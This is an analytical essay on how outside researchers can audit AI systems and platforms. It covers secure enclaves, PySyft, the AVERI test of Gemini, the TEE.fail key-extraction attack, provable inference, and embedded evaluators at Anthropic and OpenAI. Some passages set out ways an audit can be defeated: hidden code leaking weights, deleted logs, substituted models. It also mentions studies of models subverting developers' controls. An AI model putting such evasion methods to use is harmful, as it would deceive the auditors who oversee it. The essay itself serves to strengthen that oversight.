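Beers and Toner were therefore roughly right about small models and benchmarks, but premature about the rest. Work on the basic tools was still under way in May 2026, when more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on how third parties can produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists confidential computing, which includes enclaves, among the topics.

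### A real model in 2026

Other groups were developing similar methods. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on a model inside an enclave and produced signed evidence linking the scores to the model and the test. But they ran it on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights were already public.

In August 2026, eighteen months after Beers and Toner's article, Google supplied a model that was actually secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched that January, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute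 ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts.

AVERI's run differed from the 2024 trial in several ways:

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Unused prompts from a private benchmark |
| Hardware | AMD processor and NVIDIA H100 | Intel processor and NVIDIA H100 |
| Host of the enclave | Microsoft | Google |
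| Attestation services | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Published score | None | None |

The pilot was a real advance because both sides now had something to lose, but the model was a modest choice. Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest of its 2.5 family, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and the model had been generally available for more than a year. It also fitted on a single H100, so the pilot did not address timing leaks between chips. In their 2026 report, Trask and colleagues list larger clusters and ways of masking a model's architecture as the next steps, both of which were already on the 2024 list.

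The public learned little about Gemini from the exercise. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and MINT Research notes that nobody published a safety score. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, said AVERI took no payment for the work.

In the 2026 report, Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing costs, whereas Beers and Toner say that the technology removed the need for extensive legal review in the earlier audits. Enclaves may well make legal agreements easier to reach, but two organisations with valuable secrets evidently still want lawyers to review the terms.

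### Keeping the code private

In the 2024 trial, Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions. Beers and Toner acknowledge this and say OpenMined was developing features to let researchers keep their code private too. By August 2026, OpenMined had a tool for this, called syft-restrict.

Each side approves a computation in the enclave by reading its code. If the owner's code is secret, the evaluator can't tell whether it copies the questions and sends them out. With syft-restrict, an owner can hide parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator then knows that the hidden parts contain only permitted operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, but not which ones or in what order. An evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

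A ban on network functions doesn't prevent every leak, since the evaluation's result is meant to leave the enclave. Hidden evaluation code could use ordinary arithmetic to try to pack pieces of the weights into that result. Trask and colleagues say that the list for evaluators must also exclude functions that leak the owner's intellectual property, but this is hard to judge one function at a time, because harmless steps can add up to a leak. Limiting the size of the output would help, since a single score can hold much less of a model than a million words of text.

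The Google pilot did not fully use this protection. Gemini relied on Google's proprietary functions, and the partners decided that rewriting it with open-source ones would be too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts stayed within the list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

AVERI protected its grading in a simpler way. Its staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them outside the enclave, so there was no grading code inside for Google to ask to review. Any evaluator who needs only the model's text could do the same. Someone studying the model's internal activity would usually have to run more of the analysis inside the enclave, and would need a working way to keep that code private.

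### Trusting the machine

Enclave security depends on secret keys built into the chip. Someone who extracts these keys can forge an attestation, and both parties might then send their secrets to an unprotected machine.

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent server processors. It requires physical access to the machine and administrator control over it. The researchers extracted keys used to sign attestations on Intel hardware, and showed that forged proofs could also undermine the protection of NVIDIA's graphics chips. They also demonstrated leaks of secret data from AMD's enclaves. Intel and AMD say their enclaves are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Given the attack, Trask and colleagues were too confident when they stated in 2026 that a cloud provider could not recover the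 data even by physically inspecting the memory.

The choice of host therefore matters a lot. In 2024 Microsoft hosted the enclave, and it neither owned the model nor evaluated it. In 2026 Google both hosted the enclave and owned the model. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not independently rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published source code, because each build required private signing keys. Given this and the uninspected code, AVERI had to place considerable trust in the company it was testing. Isaac and colleagues at Google leave out these conditions when they write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

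The pilot's design protects well against prompts accidentally ending up in a log and later in a training set. That is a more ordinary danger than Google attacking its own cloud service to read some safety prompts, which is very hard to imagine. But a government with classified questions about weapons would have to consider a deliberate attack, by the host or by someone who had infiltrated it.

Commercial use may expose more weaknesses. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI is testing enclaves to keep customers' prompts private, and that some smaller companies already sell such a service. He also describes how a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts sent to AI providers to see whether anyone would use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to many providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including one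 that runs only enclave-based services. Three providers are a tiny sample, and disconnecting them doesn't show that anyone broke into an enclave, since prompts can also leak before they reach one.

A neutral host and an independent attestation service would reduce how much an evaluator has to trust the model's owner. But the host would hold the weights in a building the owner doesn't control, where a physical attack could expose them. A company might accept this risk for a small model like Flash-Lite, but it would probably insist on hosting the enclave itself for its best unreleased model. The evaluator would then have to decide which questions it was willing to send.

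## From technical access to legal access

Beers and Toner conclude that owners no longer have "conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers, and then turn to the law. They want policymakers to protect researchers from retaliation and to support projects that owners would rather decline.

The audits of LinkedIn and Dailymotion support Beers and Toner's conclusion for questions about a platform's logs. If another platform refuses such a question on privacy grounds, it should have to explain why the same method wouldn't work there. The enclave trial supports the conclusion less strongly, because neither side had real secrets at stake. Also, in both cases the researchers could write their questions in advance as code, which isn't possible for everything an outsider might want to know.

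### Questions that are hard to write as code

The access a researcher needs depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to find unlawful discrimination, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Judging what a criminal could do with a stolen model may require access to its architecture and weights. Some inquiries also have to cover a company's governance controls and design decisions. For example, a researcher has to read documents and talk to people to learn whether managers ignored a safety team's warning.

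Tlaie and Farrell sort tests of a model in a similar way. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, needs only prompts and replies. Testing whether a particular record was in the training data may require the probabilities behind the replies, and tracing how groups of neurons produce an answer requires much fuller access. Even with an enclave for such tests, a researcher exploring a model's internals often doesn't know at the start where to look.

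Each new idea then means new code for the owner to approve. If the owner took a day to review each of 40 rounds, the reviews alone would take eight working weeks. The owner could instead approve a whole session, with a cap on how much information may leave the enclave. That would be much faster, but the owner's staff would be agreeing to a test without knowing what the researcher would try.

### The owner's veto

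Beers and Toner point out that in every deployment so far, the owner could approve or deny any question. To approve one, the owner's staff decide both whether the code would leak a secret and whether the company wants the question answered. Only the first decision concerns privacy, security or intellectual property. A company that expects an embarrassing answer can refuse the question even if the code is safe.

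The companies in the two cases may also be unrepresentative because they volunteered. Dailymotion let researchers examine whether its algorithms amplified suggestive videos, and the results were reassuring. A platform that already knew its algorithms amplified such videos would have had less reason to take part.

A veto can also distort the public record. Suppose researchers propose ten questions and the owner approves only the six whose answers it expects to like. Even if all six published results were accurate, readers would get too favourable an impression. Publishing the refused questions alongside the answers would reduce this problem and require no new technology.

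### Safe harbour for researchers

Beers and Toner's first recommendation is a legal safe harbour, which would protect AI auditors from account suspensions and legal reprisal. They cite *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (2024), in which Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked major AI developers to promise both kinds of protection to good-faith researchers.

A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb has to ask it for instructions. That probably breaks the company's rules, and the company could end the study by suspending the researcher's account. Researchers also risk claims of copyright infringement or breach of contract, for instance if they collect data automatically from a website. NTIA notes that a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, may have limited how far the main US anti-hacking law applies to such work, but that researchers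 still fear the law.

A safe harbour would have drawbacks. Someone would have to tell good-faith researchers from people who merely claim to be doing research, and a company that can't suspend accounts quickly might fail to stop real misuse. Conditions would help, such as requiring researchers to report dangerous findings privately before publishing them.

The recommendation for a safe harbour has little to do with OpenMined's technology. A safe harbour protects people who study a system without its owner's help, but it doesn't give them logs or weights. Researchers who use PySyft already have the owner's permission. Policymakers could have adopted a safe harbour before anyone built PySyft, and the argument for it would still hold if both of Beers and Toner's case studies had failed.

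### Research that the owner would decline

In their second recommendation, Beers and Toner call for the law to require owners to comply with important research that they would otherwise veto. Their example is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), a US bill that Senators Coons, Portman and Klobuchar announced in December 2021. It was still a proposal when they wrote, more than three years later.

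Suppose a video platform refused to let a researcher count the new accounts it had steered towards gambling videos. Under the bill, the researcher could take the project to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds academic research. If the agency approved the project, the platform would have to make the relevant internal information available. But the bill covers social media companies, so it would not help someone trying to evaluate a language model such as Claude.

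Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already obliges the largest online platforms to give data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. A national regulator vets the researchers. A platform can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data.

Detailed rules for this procedure took effect in October 2025. They let the regulator require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse data on a controlled system instead of receiving a copy. Researchers in such an environment may still see individual records, which PySyft would hide from them.

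Article 40 largely separates two decisions that PySyft's workflow combines. The regulator decides whether the research deserves an answer, and the platform can raise only limited objections to providing the data. Beers and Toner's argument seems most useful for handling those objections. A platform worried about its users' privacy could offer access through PySyft instead, and a regulator could point to PySyft when a platform claims that no safe alternative exists.

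Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models, and it can appoint independent experts to do so. Those experts work on the Commission's questions, so an academic with a different question gains no right of access.

Legal powers can still produce weak scrutiny. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors followed a standard rooted in financial auditing, which relies on inspecting documents, interviewing managers and checking that controls work at a given moment. These methods suit financial records better than recommender systems, which respond differently to every user.

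The DSA's auditors had the legal mandate that the researchers at LinkedIn and Dailymotion lacked, but did not have adequate methods. This gives policymakers a reason to keep working on the technology alongside the law.

### Deleted logs and substituted models

A company that is legally required to answer auditors' questions has more reason to cheat than one that volunteered. Beers and Toner leave this problem to future versions of the software, which could include ways to stop a company from deleting a model's logs or showing auditors a different model from the one in use.

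A private computation can run correctly and still give a wrong answer if the platform's data is incomplete. Suppose a platform recommended gambling videos to 1,000 new accounts and then deleted the records of 900 of them. The researcher's code would count only 100 accounts, a tenth of the true number, even if an enclave proved that nobody had altered the code.

Information from a platform can also be wrong even when nothing has been deleted. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. For accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok explained 34% of the videos with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on these explanations would be judging the algorithm partly on incorrect information.

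The platform could make deletions detectable by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each day's log when the day ends. If it later removed a record, the log would no longer match the hash. The hash wouldn't reveal records left out from the start, so researchers would also need their own observations.

Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and recording what the algorithm shows them. They propose this as a better way to test compliance, but the recordings could also be used to check whether a platform's log is complete. If the platform had dropped a random 5% of its records and the simulated users had received 200 recommendations, the chance that all 200 would still be in the log is about one in 28,500 (0.95²⁰⁰). A dishonest platform would probably delete selectively, so the simulated users would have to watch the kind of content it wanted to hide. Platforms often forbid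 fake accounts, so a safe harbour would help with verification too.

An evaluator of a language model needs to know that the model it tested is the one the public uses. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes what proving this would require. The provider first commits to a model, in effect publishing a cryptographic value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider then proves that the committed model produced each reply. If the evaluator's replies and the public's replies both come with valid proofs for the same commitment, they came from the same model.

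Anthropic and its academic collaborators built a prototype called FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, takes up about 19 megabytes, and anyone can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs takes much more computation, with an overhead of about 72 times the normal work per graphics chip, and 94 times under the heaviest load.

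No company is likely to prove every reply when each proof takes that much computation, but proving a sample might be enough. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the total computation. If a company secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, 500 random checks would detect it more than 99% of the time. The company would have to learn which replies to prove only after sending them. Otherwise, it could use the right model for just those replies.

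Even then, the proof would identify only the model. A company can change a model's behavior by adding instructions and filters, so evaluators would need evidence about those as well. FlashProve's developers also don't promise that their paper, formal protocol and running code match.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026 two leading AI companies expanded access in a different way, by bringing in outside evaluators. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models.

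The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, had already suggested this model to the US government, as NTIA recorded in 2024.

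Embedding evaluators in a company suits questions that nobody can write in advance as code. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and speak to employees. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which no query on a log would show.

Embedded evaluators see a company's secrets, so the company wants control over what they publish. Sizov reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

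The terms were broader for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The chair of a House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Almost two years after Beers and Toner's article, a company could still withhold information from a parliamentary committee on grounds of commercial secrecy.

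Privacy-enhancing technologies might have helped with part of this. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If that figure came from a calculation on internal records, an expert working for the committee could in principle have rerun it through PySyft without seeing the records. But according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so people would need to see it to weigh it.

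OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit lab's own access is not comparable to that.

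Transluce's staff have six weeks on site. They can use a few models, read the models' raw reasoning and review some of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

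Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts them, they have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

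Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another of Apollo's terms, which bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI a lot of control over the kind of evidence that embedding is especially good at finding. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

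Under their published terms, both companies protect secrets by limiting whom they admit and what those people may publish, which makes embedding hard to extend to many people. Six METR researchers can't pursue every question that interests academics, journalists and foreign governments, but a PySyft server can take code from people the company has never met. An enclave can also hide an evaluator's questions from the owner, while someone who runs private tests on a company's equipment has to trust the company not to look.

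The two approaches could be combined. An embedded evaluator could check that the log on a PySyft server is complete, or that the model in an enclave is the one the company deploys, and many outside researchers could then send their questions. Owners who use PySyft could also adopt a rule from Transluce's pilot, under which Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.
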